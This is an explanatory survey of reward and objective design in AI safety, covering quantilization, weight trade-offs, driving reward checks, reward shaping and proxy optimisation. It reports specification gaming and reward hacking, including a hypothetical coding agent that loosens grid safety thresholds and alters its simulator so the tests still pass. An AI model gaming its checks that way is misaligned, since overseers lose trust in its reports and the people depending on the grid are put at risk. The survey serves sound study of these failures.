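1. Start with a *base distribution* of actions that is reasonably safe, such as the actions people would take in the same situation and how often they would take them.
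2. Rank those actions by score, and keep the top fraction q of the distribution.
3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches the argmax over the actions in that distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely to be fine, while a strict search for the highest-scoring apple might find the rotten one.

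Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under quantilization. Discarding the lower-ranked actions can multiply the probability of the others by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that the score leaves out, and h(a) is never negative, then

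$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, however bad the score is. Suppose the only harmful action does a million units of damage and has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, so the expected harm is 1. An argmax that picks this action causes a million units of damage, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 on average. The increase can reach the bound, as in the last row of the table, where choosing from the top 1% raises the chance of a trick from 1% to 100%.

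Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm can guarantee a better result. Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. Choosing the best of ten answers can therefore raise expected harm at most tenfold. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling this way from a language model that hasn't yet been trained with reinforcement learning, provided its predictions represent safe behaviour.

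A designer who knows the base distribution's expected harm, k, can choose q by comparing the average score of the top fraction q of actions with the largest possible expected harm, k/q. In the example with trick answers, k is 0.01 and the best q is about 0.14, which gives an average quality of 0.87. If common actions all score about the same, the agent gains little by departing from the base distribution, and *When to use quantilization* recommends imitating it instead.

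In exchange for the guarantee, the agent gives up any good idea that never occurs in the base distribution, and it will rarely use one that is very unusual. Ten times a small harm may also be too much, and the guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution is itself dangerous. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy distribution would come from, and an exchange in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

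The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices. Suppose damage occurs only if three particular steps happen together, each with a base probability of 1%, so that the chance of damage is one in a million. An agent that picks each step from the top 10% can raise each probability to 10%, which increases the chance of damage a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. To keep the original limit, the agent would have to apply the method to whole plans, which are much harder to sample and rank.

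Carey shows that how well quantilization works also depends on what the score leaves out. If omitted effects can be very harmful but only slightly beneficial, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If the possible harm is limited but the benefit isn't, either imitating or optimising gives a better one. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, half the actions in a base distribution might have an omitted benefit of 10 and half an omitted harm of 10, so imitation averages zero. If the harmful actions score higher, choosing from the top half always causes a harm of 10.

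Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores and found that they did better than optimisers but often no better than imitators. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of for moving forward. In Video Pinball, it left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, the agents trained to maximise the score got high scores but poor true results, and the quantilizers did better by that second measure. Quantilizers did much better than imitators in Hopper, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. The trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, so they could fall short of the theoretical guarantee.

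Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimise less strongly in general would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It discusses a narrower option, which is to limit how far ahead the agent is rewarded for planning during training. This can prevent some multi-step strategies that exploit a faulty score, while still letting the agent optimise over short periods.

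## How are terms and weights chosen, and how do those choices fail?

Designers usually write faulty scores by accident, unlike Carey, who did so on purpose. Even when a score's terms are sensible, its weights can lead the agent to make trade-offs its designer would reject.

### Weights as exchange rates

A weight works like an exchange rate between the units of two terms. *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) measures a controller's performance by its average accuracy minus 0.02 times its average cost, so one unit of cost equals two percentage points of accuracy. Answering directly costs 1, and resampling, which means running the model again with some randomness, costs 2. Resampling is therefore worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than two percentage points.

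Penalties for mistakes work the same way. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), an agent can continue, get help or quit. A right answer is worth 1, quitting 0 and a wrong answer −w. If the agent is right with probability p, answering beats quitting when p − w(1 − p) is above zero, or

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

The paper sets w, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0.5 for mathematics and general-knowledge questions, so the agent should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one third. A user who would rather have no answer than one with a 60% chance of being wrong needs a w above two thirds. Verifying an answer lowers the score by 0.1, and turning a wrong answer into a right one raises it by 1.5, so verification is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 6.7 percentage points.

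### Scale, overlap and compromise

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its term. Suppose a controller calculates a search's token penalty by dividing the number of tokens by 2,000 and multiplying the result by a weight of 0.5. A search that uses 1,000 tokens then has a penalty of 0.25. If someone changes the divisor to 10,000, the penalty falls to 0.05. The effective weight on each token has fallen fivefold, although the settings file still lists a weight of 0.5. If the search has a gain of 0.2, its score rises from −0.05 to 0.15, which makes it better than stopping at 0 instead of worse.

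Liu and colleagues suggest raising the cost weight for a fast service and lowering it for an analysis service. Copying a weight from one service to another is safe only if both use the same divisor.

Clipping can also change a weight. Knox's course slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the goal. If the training software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal.

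Overlapping terms count the same thing twice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repairs, both of which cover damage to the car itself. Suppose the car has to hit either a barrier, doing $8,000 of damage to itself, or a parked car, doing $4,000 to itself and $6,000 to the parked car. Hitting the barrier is better because it does less total damage, $8,000 rather than $10,000. But if the collision term covers all the damage and the repair term counts the car's own damage again, the total penalty is 16,000 for the barrier and 14,000 for the parked car, so the car hits the parked car. Removing the car's own repairs from the collision term fixes this.

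A weighted sum can also make some options impossible to choose. Suppose an assistant can write a reply that is thorough but slow, rated (1, 0), one that is quick but superficial, rated (0, 1), or a compromise, rated (0.4, 0.4). With non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ that aren't both zero, the compromise scores

$$0.4w_1 + 0.4w_2 \;\le\; 0.8\max(w_1, w_2) \;<\; \max(w_1, w_2)$$

and the larger weight is the score of one of the extremes. The compromise therefore never wins, and no amount of tuning can change that. Multiplying the ratings would select it, with 0.16 against 0 for each extreme.

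The sum is right here if only the average ratings matter, because an agent that alternates between the extremes averages 0.5 on both, which is better than 0.4. The sum is a mistake if each reply has to be both thorough and quick, a case where additive independence fails.

### Driving rewards in 2021

Driving is a good test of hand-set weights because people largely agree on which drives are good. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents with reinforcement learning, and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discounting, ending conditions and time steps, so the researchers got the missing details by writing to the papers' authors. They applied eight sanity checks:

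| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive |
| Preference order | The reward ranks a drive above one that everyone prefers |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts risks that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something bad that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term |
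| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem it set the agent |

Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

The second check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards had enough detail for this comparison, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher total, usually because small rewards for progress add up. If a car gets 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing, its total is 3, while the parked car gets 0. One of the seven, a reward for highway driving, gave up to 1 per step for speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed more than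 offset the penalty for a collision.

### The indifference-point test

Under the other two rewards, parking scored higher than a guaranteed crash, but a real driver faces only a small chance of crashing. To find out how much risk is acceptable under a given reward, Knox and colleagues used the continuity axiom to look for the probability of a crash at which driving and parking are equally good.

Suppose reaching the destination is worth 10, crashing −100 and staying parked 0. If the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and parking are equally good when

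$$10p - 100(1-p) = 0$$

which gives p = 10/11. The reward therefore accepts up to one crash for every ten successful trips. This is close to a real case. One of the two rewards that passed the previous check gave 1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision, along with a penalty of 0.01 per step.

The researchers converted each indifference point into a distance. Since the crash happens halfway, a car that makes successful trips of length L drives

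$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

per crash. With trips of 10 kilometres, the example accepts a crash every 105 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to change the value of a crash from −100 to about −1,000,000.

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do in the United States. They made this rough estimate by multiplying the crash rate of all drivers that age by 37, but the gap is too large for the imprecision to matter. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

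Reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so the sizes of the rewards determine which gambles an agent will take, even if the designers never thought about probabilities. Checking that the rewards rank outcomes in the right order doesn't show which gambles those are. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses returns of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. The order is right, but driving with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the agent would choose it over parking.

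One could defend small crash penalties by arguing that an agent learning to drive crashes constantly, so a large penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the agent improves, or that the agent could start with better driving skills. In either case, the final reward would still reflect the risk people accept.

Designers can also replace weights with priorities. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a driving system that considers four goals in strict order: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. Each goal has a threshold, so that a lower goal can decide between options that are good enough on the higher ones. Without a threshold for safety, even a tiny difference in risk would override traffic rules and comfort. The designer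 therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which takes the same judgement as setting the crash penalty.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or terms until they liked the result. In a later survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, reported in Knox's slides, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

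In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), experts designed rewards for a simulated creature that has to move between food and water. According to Knox's slides, 68% of them *overfitted*, meaning that they chose a reward that suited one training setup but did worse in another. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a particular learning algorithm, but finally chose one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. When food and water were 15 steps apart instead of five, 53% of the experts' rewards failed to express the task.

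Most participants (83%) ranked the creature's conditions by how desirable they were and gave each a number. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The order is sensible, but the agent maximises the total over time, so a creature that stays beside the water can collect 0.3 at every step and may end up with more than if it made long trips to the food.

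Weighted sums remain common in driving research. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions in their 2024 review added their terms together, and that none adapted to the driving context. Many gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car bumped a wall or hit a pedestrian at speed. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) used a sum of eight terms, and *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a sum of four, including a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane.

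Language models can now do the trial and error. A model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a robot arm had to press a button. The arm succeeded in 89% of attempts when trained on the best of eight rewards and in none when trained on the worst. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights.

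The search is only as good as the measure that guides it. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots. Of 67 policies for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine achieved at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot could score about as well by hopping backwards. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are few, but the backwards hopping shows that the benchmark's reward is faulty regardless of their ratings.

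*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted failures across 20 tasks for robot hands. Of the rewards written by Eureka, one of the best-known automated systems, 21.2% gave the agent no useful guidance and 10.4% let it earn a high reward while failing the task. The figures for a second system, URDP, were 12.6% and 4.7%.

### Scoring outcomes instead of methods

In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig advise designers to measure what they want achieved, not how they think the agent should behave. Knox and colleagues found that in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, designers had instead rewarded cars for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping to one lane or steering straight. Giving an agent extra reward as a hint is called *reward shaping*. Designers use it because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long drive has little to learn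 from.

A reward added to guide an agent can change which behaviour is best. Knox's slides describe an agent that should reach a goal square on a grid as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step until it arrives expresses this exactly, because the total is minus the number of steps. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal, it can collect reward forever by stepping away and back again. Similarly, a hotel assistant that earned 0.1 for each check of its answer and lost 0.05 for the effort would never stop checking, because each check would gain it 0.05.

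*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a problem with the reward in Roach, a popular system for training simulated cars. Roach rewarded the car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator often stayed red for a long time and green only briefly, so some cars learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red one.

Terms for real outcomes also conflict, but their trade-offs can be worth making. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a penalty for using fuel discourages a car from accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. With the right weights, avoiding the collision counts for far more than saving fuel, so the car accelerates. A bonus for staying in the centre of the lane has no such right weight, because passengers don't want to be in the centre for its own sake.

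### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A method from 1999 by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gives hints without this risk. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state is, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor. On the grid, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a step towards the goal then earns 1 and a step away loses 1, so going back and forth earns nothing overall.

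If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the additions over an endless run sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't affect. It therefore cancels when the agent compares policies, like a term that is the same for every action. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues prove that in endless tasks this kind of shaping preserves the order of all patterns of behaviour if and only if they share the same distribution of starting states. In a task that ends, the sum also contains the potential of the final state, so the designer should set the potential of every final state to zero.

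A designer can also fade the hints out during training, or put them into the agent's initial behaviour or value estimates instead of its reward. Knox cautions that people often overlook the assumptions behind the 1999 guarantee, such as the assumption that the agent stores a separate value for every state. The slides recommend writing the true reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function and plotting both totals during training. If the shaped total rises while the true one falls, the agent is exploiting the hints. None of the eight closely examined driving papers that used shaping described it separately from the true reward.

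Shaping helps in practice, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), although it can teach a car to follow slow traffic indefinitely. Experiments by Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the scale of training. They replaced Roach's shaped reward with a simple one, the percentage of the route completed at each step, which they reduced for lesser violations such as speeding. Any major violation ended the drive. With training batches of 256 samples, the agent's driving score was 34 with Roach's reward and 21 with the simple one. With batches of 1,024, it was only 2 with Roach's reward and 38 with the simple one. The agent trained with the simple reward later scored 64 with 300 million samples.

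The simple reward still fails the crash-or-park check. A full route earns 100 and a collision subtracts 1, so a car that crashes halfway gets 49 and a parked car gets 0. Parking is never the better choice, however high the crash rate. The researchers kept the penalty small so that a car early in training wouldn't lose reward by starting to drive, and a car that finishes without any violation still scores highest. That may be enough in a simulator, but for a real car that can't drive perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give safety relative to progress.

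### Asking people for the trade-off

The most direct way to set that rate is to run the indifference-point test in reverse, by asking people how much risk they accept and calculating the weight from their answer. If they would accept one crash per 100,000 successful trips and a success is worth 10, a crash should be worth −1,000,000.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. A one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone would then subtract $1.16 from the value of a trip.

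Other outcomes are harder to value. One taxi service might drop every passenger off halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, but Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes. The value of getting halfway also depends on the passenger's reason for the trip, which might be to buy urgent medicine or a snack from the pharmacy.

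Little evidence shows how well direct questioning works for driving. The researchers knew of no driving agent whose objective was expressed in money. In more recent slides, Knox says that reward design has no established best practices, and recommends choosing a few outcomes, starting with a weighted sum, and adjusting it until it ranks gambles between those outcomes as the designer would.

### Learning from comparisons

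People often find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to give either a number. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used such comparisons first to help people set weights and then to replace manual tuning. When there are no ties, their coefficient is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and a person rank the same way, and Q the number they rank differently. It is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement.

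Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. For pairs of recorded landings, all of them could see each landing's total reward and which landing an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient after every change to the weights. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. With so few participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Tuning still took many changes, an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it.

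The researchers then trained models to find the reward automatically. The standard method assumes that the chance of a person preferring one drive to another depends on the difference between their returns:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

For example, if the first drive's return is higher by 2, the person is expected to prefer it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A new method that maximises a smooth version of the coefficient matched or beat the standard method on three simulated tasks. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it was better at capturing distinct driving styles.

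Comparing drives with known endings doesn't show how much risk people accept. If people rank a safe drive above parking and parking above a crash, a crash value of −50 fits that ranking as well as one of −1,000,000, and the coefficient is 1 for both. The coefficients can differ only if the comparisons include gambles. Suppose people also rank a 10% chance of crashing below parking. The reward with −50 then misranks one of the six pairs, and its coefficient falls to 0.67. The standard method infers distances between returns from how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as their attitude to risk.

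Knox and colleagues add that nobody can measure how accurate a learned reward is without already knowing the right one. The sanity checks can catch some errors. Many learning methods also take the list of terms as given and learn only the weights.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from the reward that a designer has written but doesn't take it literally. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the situations they had in mind. If w is the set of weights they really want, Bayes' rule gives

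$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto P(\text{written reward} \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Weights that would lead to the same good behaviour in the situations the designer considered remain about as plausible as before, even if they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The agent therefore stays uncertain about other situations.

Suppose the hotel assistant's designer tested it only on bookings that employees could cancel, where a wrong answer was worth 0. When a non-refundable booking comes up, an assistant that takes the score literally still values a wrong answer at 0, so it searches. An assistant that considers 0 and −40 equally likely values for a wrong answer uses their average, −20. Searching then has an expected utility of 6.0 and asking has 6.4, so this assistant asks.

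*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment and combines them into a probability distribution over the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) also chooses which environment the designer should look at next. In simulations starting from six different environments, the average of the inferred rewards led to better results than the reward the designer wrote. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward made the car crash even though a simple measure of difficulty rated the environment easy.

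These methods depend on an accurate model of how designers write rewards. The 2021 test used a simulated designer with a known true reward, and real designers may be less predictable. Most of the experts Booth and colleagues studied overlooked how rewards add up over time, so an agent that assumed their rewards worked could draw the wrong conclusion about what they wanted.

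## What happens to the things a score leaves out?

Asking people for their trade-offs can set the weights on a list of terms, but it can't add a term that nobody listed. The list can leave out things people want because they are hard to measure or because the designer never thought of them. If those things take up resources that an agent could spend on its score, maximising the score tends to use them up.

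### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's true utility and the cost of a state both rise with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed budget. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The agent maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. True utility, cost and the proxy are all continuous, meaning that they change without jumps as the attributes change.

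If the agent settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose that an omitted attribute were still above its bound. The agent could then do two things:

1. Lower that attribute slightly, which frees part of the budget and doesn't change the proxy.
2. Spend what it has freed on an attribute in the proxy, which raises the proxy.

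The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, so the old state didn't maximise the proxy. The proof doesn't use the true utility function, so the result holds however much people care about the omitted attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of their four values. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

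Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 4, diversity and well-being start at 5, and none can go below 0. True utility is 18, and the squares add up to 82, below the limit of 100. If the agent first uses the spare attention, it can raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, which brings true utility to its maximum of 20. The proxy can still rise, so the agent keeps taking attention from diversity and well-being until both are at 0 and the other two are at about 7.1. True utility is then 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually left people worse off than at the start.

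A score can also leave out a safety margin. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and maximises a reward for few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

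### When the agent has no reason to use something up

The proof depends on the shared budget. If happiness and beauty each had a separate budget, lowering beauty would free no resources for happiness, so an agent maximising happiness would have no reason to lower beauty. An omitted attribute is also safer if the included ones depend on it. For example, a website that loses all its users earns no revenue, so an agent scored on revenue alone still has some reason to keep them.

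An agent may also care to some extent about what its score leaves out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities of its work, only some of which an evaluator measures. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluator's rewards and 1 − λ to what its designers want. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, though it may still put in some.

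For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluator rewards only one of them, and λ is one half. The measured quality has an effective weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality instead of splitting it equally. True quality falls by only about 5%. Wang and Huang's result therefore shows that some distortion is unavoidable in their model, but not that it is serious. The unmeasured quality gets no effort only in special cases, such as when a small amount of effort would achieve too little to be worthwhile.

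They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of the pairs need checking and the checking budget grows only in line with the number of tools, evaluators will check a smaller and smaller fraction of the pairs that need it. But the share that need checking could fall if many tools in a large collection have nothing to do with each other.

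### An example with happiness and beauty

An attribute at its lower bound isn't always a bad result. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when it is, using a world with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y. Neither attribute can go below 0, and the budget is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

so each further unit of an attribute uses up twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64.

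Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises x alone. The next table shows its path from (3, 3), assuming it uses the spare budget before giving up any beauty.

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | **6.58** |
| Trading beauty for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trading further | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
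| End | **4.25** | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds less than 0.08 to happiness, but the agent still gives it up because beauty has no weight in the proxy.

If the agent starts at (2, 2), it reaches the same final state. True utility then rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing, but it falls well short of the 6.64 that was possible.

### Which conditions guarantee harm?

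Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem uses a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either over budget or below that level. Formally, the set of states that are within budget and at or above the level is closed and bounded, even when the attributes' lower bounds are ignored. The condition typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. If it holds, maximising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

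Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one way, because it doesn't guarantee harm under the existing lower bounds. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, but the agent that starts at (2, 2) still improves the world because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −1, that agent would end with a true utility of about 3.3, which is worse than its start. If beauty could fall to −10, it would end at about −5.7.

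Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If utility can never fall below some level, every affordable state is at or above that level, including states in which an attribute has fallen without limit. Suppose true utility in the example were

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states in the same order as x + y, and maximising happiness still leads to the same bad corner, but Compactness no longer holds. So the condition can't be what explains the failure.

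Neth proposes two replacements:

| Condition | What it requires | What follows from maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Balance | In every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its lower bound | The result is worse than the best feasible state |
| Actual Balance | Some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the present | The result is worse than the present |

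Minimal Balance holds in the example from either start, because the best state has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), since no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2), which is worth only 4. Neither condition holds in another of Neth's cases, where x and y are at least 0, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The best state in that case has no x, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximum at the same state.

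The new conditions also require less information from the utility function. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only that the best states be identified, so neither depends on how far apart the utilities are.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The earlier theorem shows that the omitted attribute ends at its minimum, and Actual Balance is the condition that any such state is worse than the present. A designer can still use it by asking, for each omitted attribute, whether any gain elsewhere would make up for having as little of that attribute as possible. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for all of them being insignificant.

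These results describe the end state of optimisation and don't show how soon the harm begins. In the table, true utility rises before it falls. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, praises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for formalising several important ideas, but doubts that maximising expected utility is a good model of how AI systems will behave by default. An agent that makes a few choices from a short list may never get near the state the theorem describes.

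### Including every attribute with the wrong weights

A designer who includes every attribute in the score can still get the trade-offs wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about. Maximising such a proxy always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. But every state on that frontier can result from maximising some proxy of this kind, so if people consider one of those states terrible, a proxy that includes everything they value can still lead to it.

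One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and has two objectives, to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers. If it gives too little weight to satisfaction, it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as it can, even though customers hate them.

Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist, but do not show that they are likely. In the happiness example, even a rough weight on beauty avoids most of the damage. If the proxy is x + wy, the agent gives up all beauty only when w is 1/19 or less. With a weight of one half instead of the correct 1, it ends with a true utility of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. A rough weight is enough here because each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. If the budget were x + y ≤ 5, any weight below 1 would make the agent give up all beauty.

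### A dilemma for decision theory

Decision theory recommends maximising a utility function, and Neth asks which one a person or an AI system should use. A *broad* utility function includes everything that matters, but nobody can write it down. A *narrow* one, such as profit or the number of papers, is easy to write down but fails as a proxy for what matters when someone maximises it for long enough. Neth applies this to public policy as well as AI, arguing that cost-benefit analysis and the metrics used in effective altruism face the same problem.

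Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information a safe broad objective would need. The designer has to write the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so it must in effect contain a long list of safe alternatives. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to achieve any given outcome. Identifying a safe outcome takes about 10 bits and the list needs about a million entries, so the objective needs roughly 10 million bits, or about a megabyte. The researchers think a real coding agent would need far more, because specifying a single outcome could take terabytes.

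Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In practice, people who learn that one blackout is bad can infer that similar ones are bad too. The researchers also consider groups of outcomes that share the same value, and find that grouping doesn't help if a whole group is as hard to achieve as a single outcome in it. Whether real outcomes form such groups is an open question, so the theorem defines the difficulty precisely but doesn't establish how large it is.

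How much the dilemma matters in a given case depends on how much utility the proxy loses. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the true utility of the best state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. In the example this is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40, after rounding. Learning to measure beauty and include it correctly is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 2.40 units of utility. *Actual proxy loss* uses the present state in place of the best one. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), so following the proxy from (2, 2) is a gain.

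### Why obeying the axioms doesn't help

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy their four axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function. Nobody has to write that function down, which might seem to avoid the dilemma.

However, the axioms only require preferences to be consistent with each other. An agent that ranks every gamble only by its expected amount of happiness satisfies all four axioms while it destroys beauty. Neth points out that an AI system could obey the axioms and still kill everyone, so learning that it obeys them should not reassure anyone about its safety. Requiring the agent to adopt people's own preferences as well would be no easier than writing the broad function, because under the theorem's assumptions, learning someone's complete preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function.

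### Keeping the omitted attributes fixed

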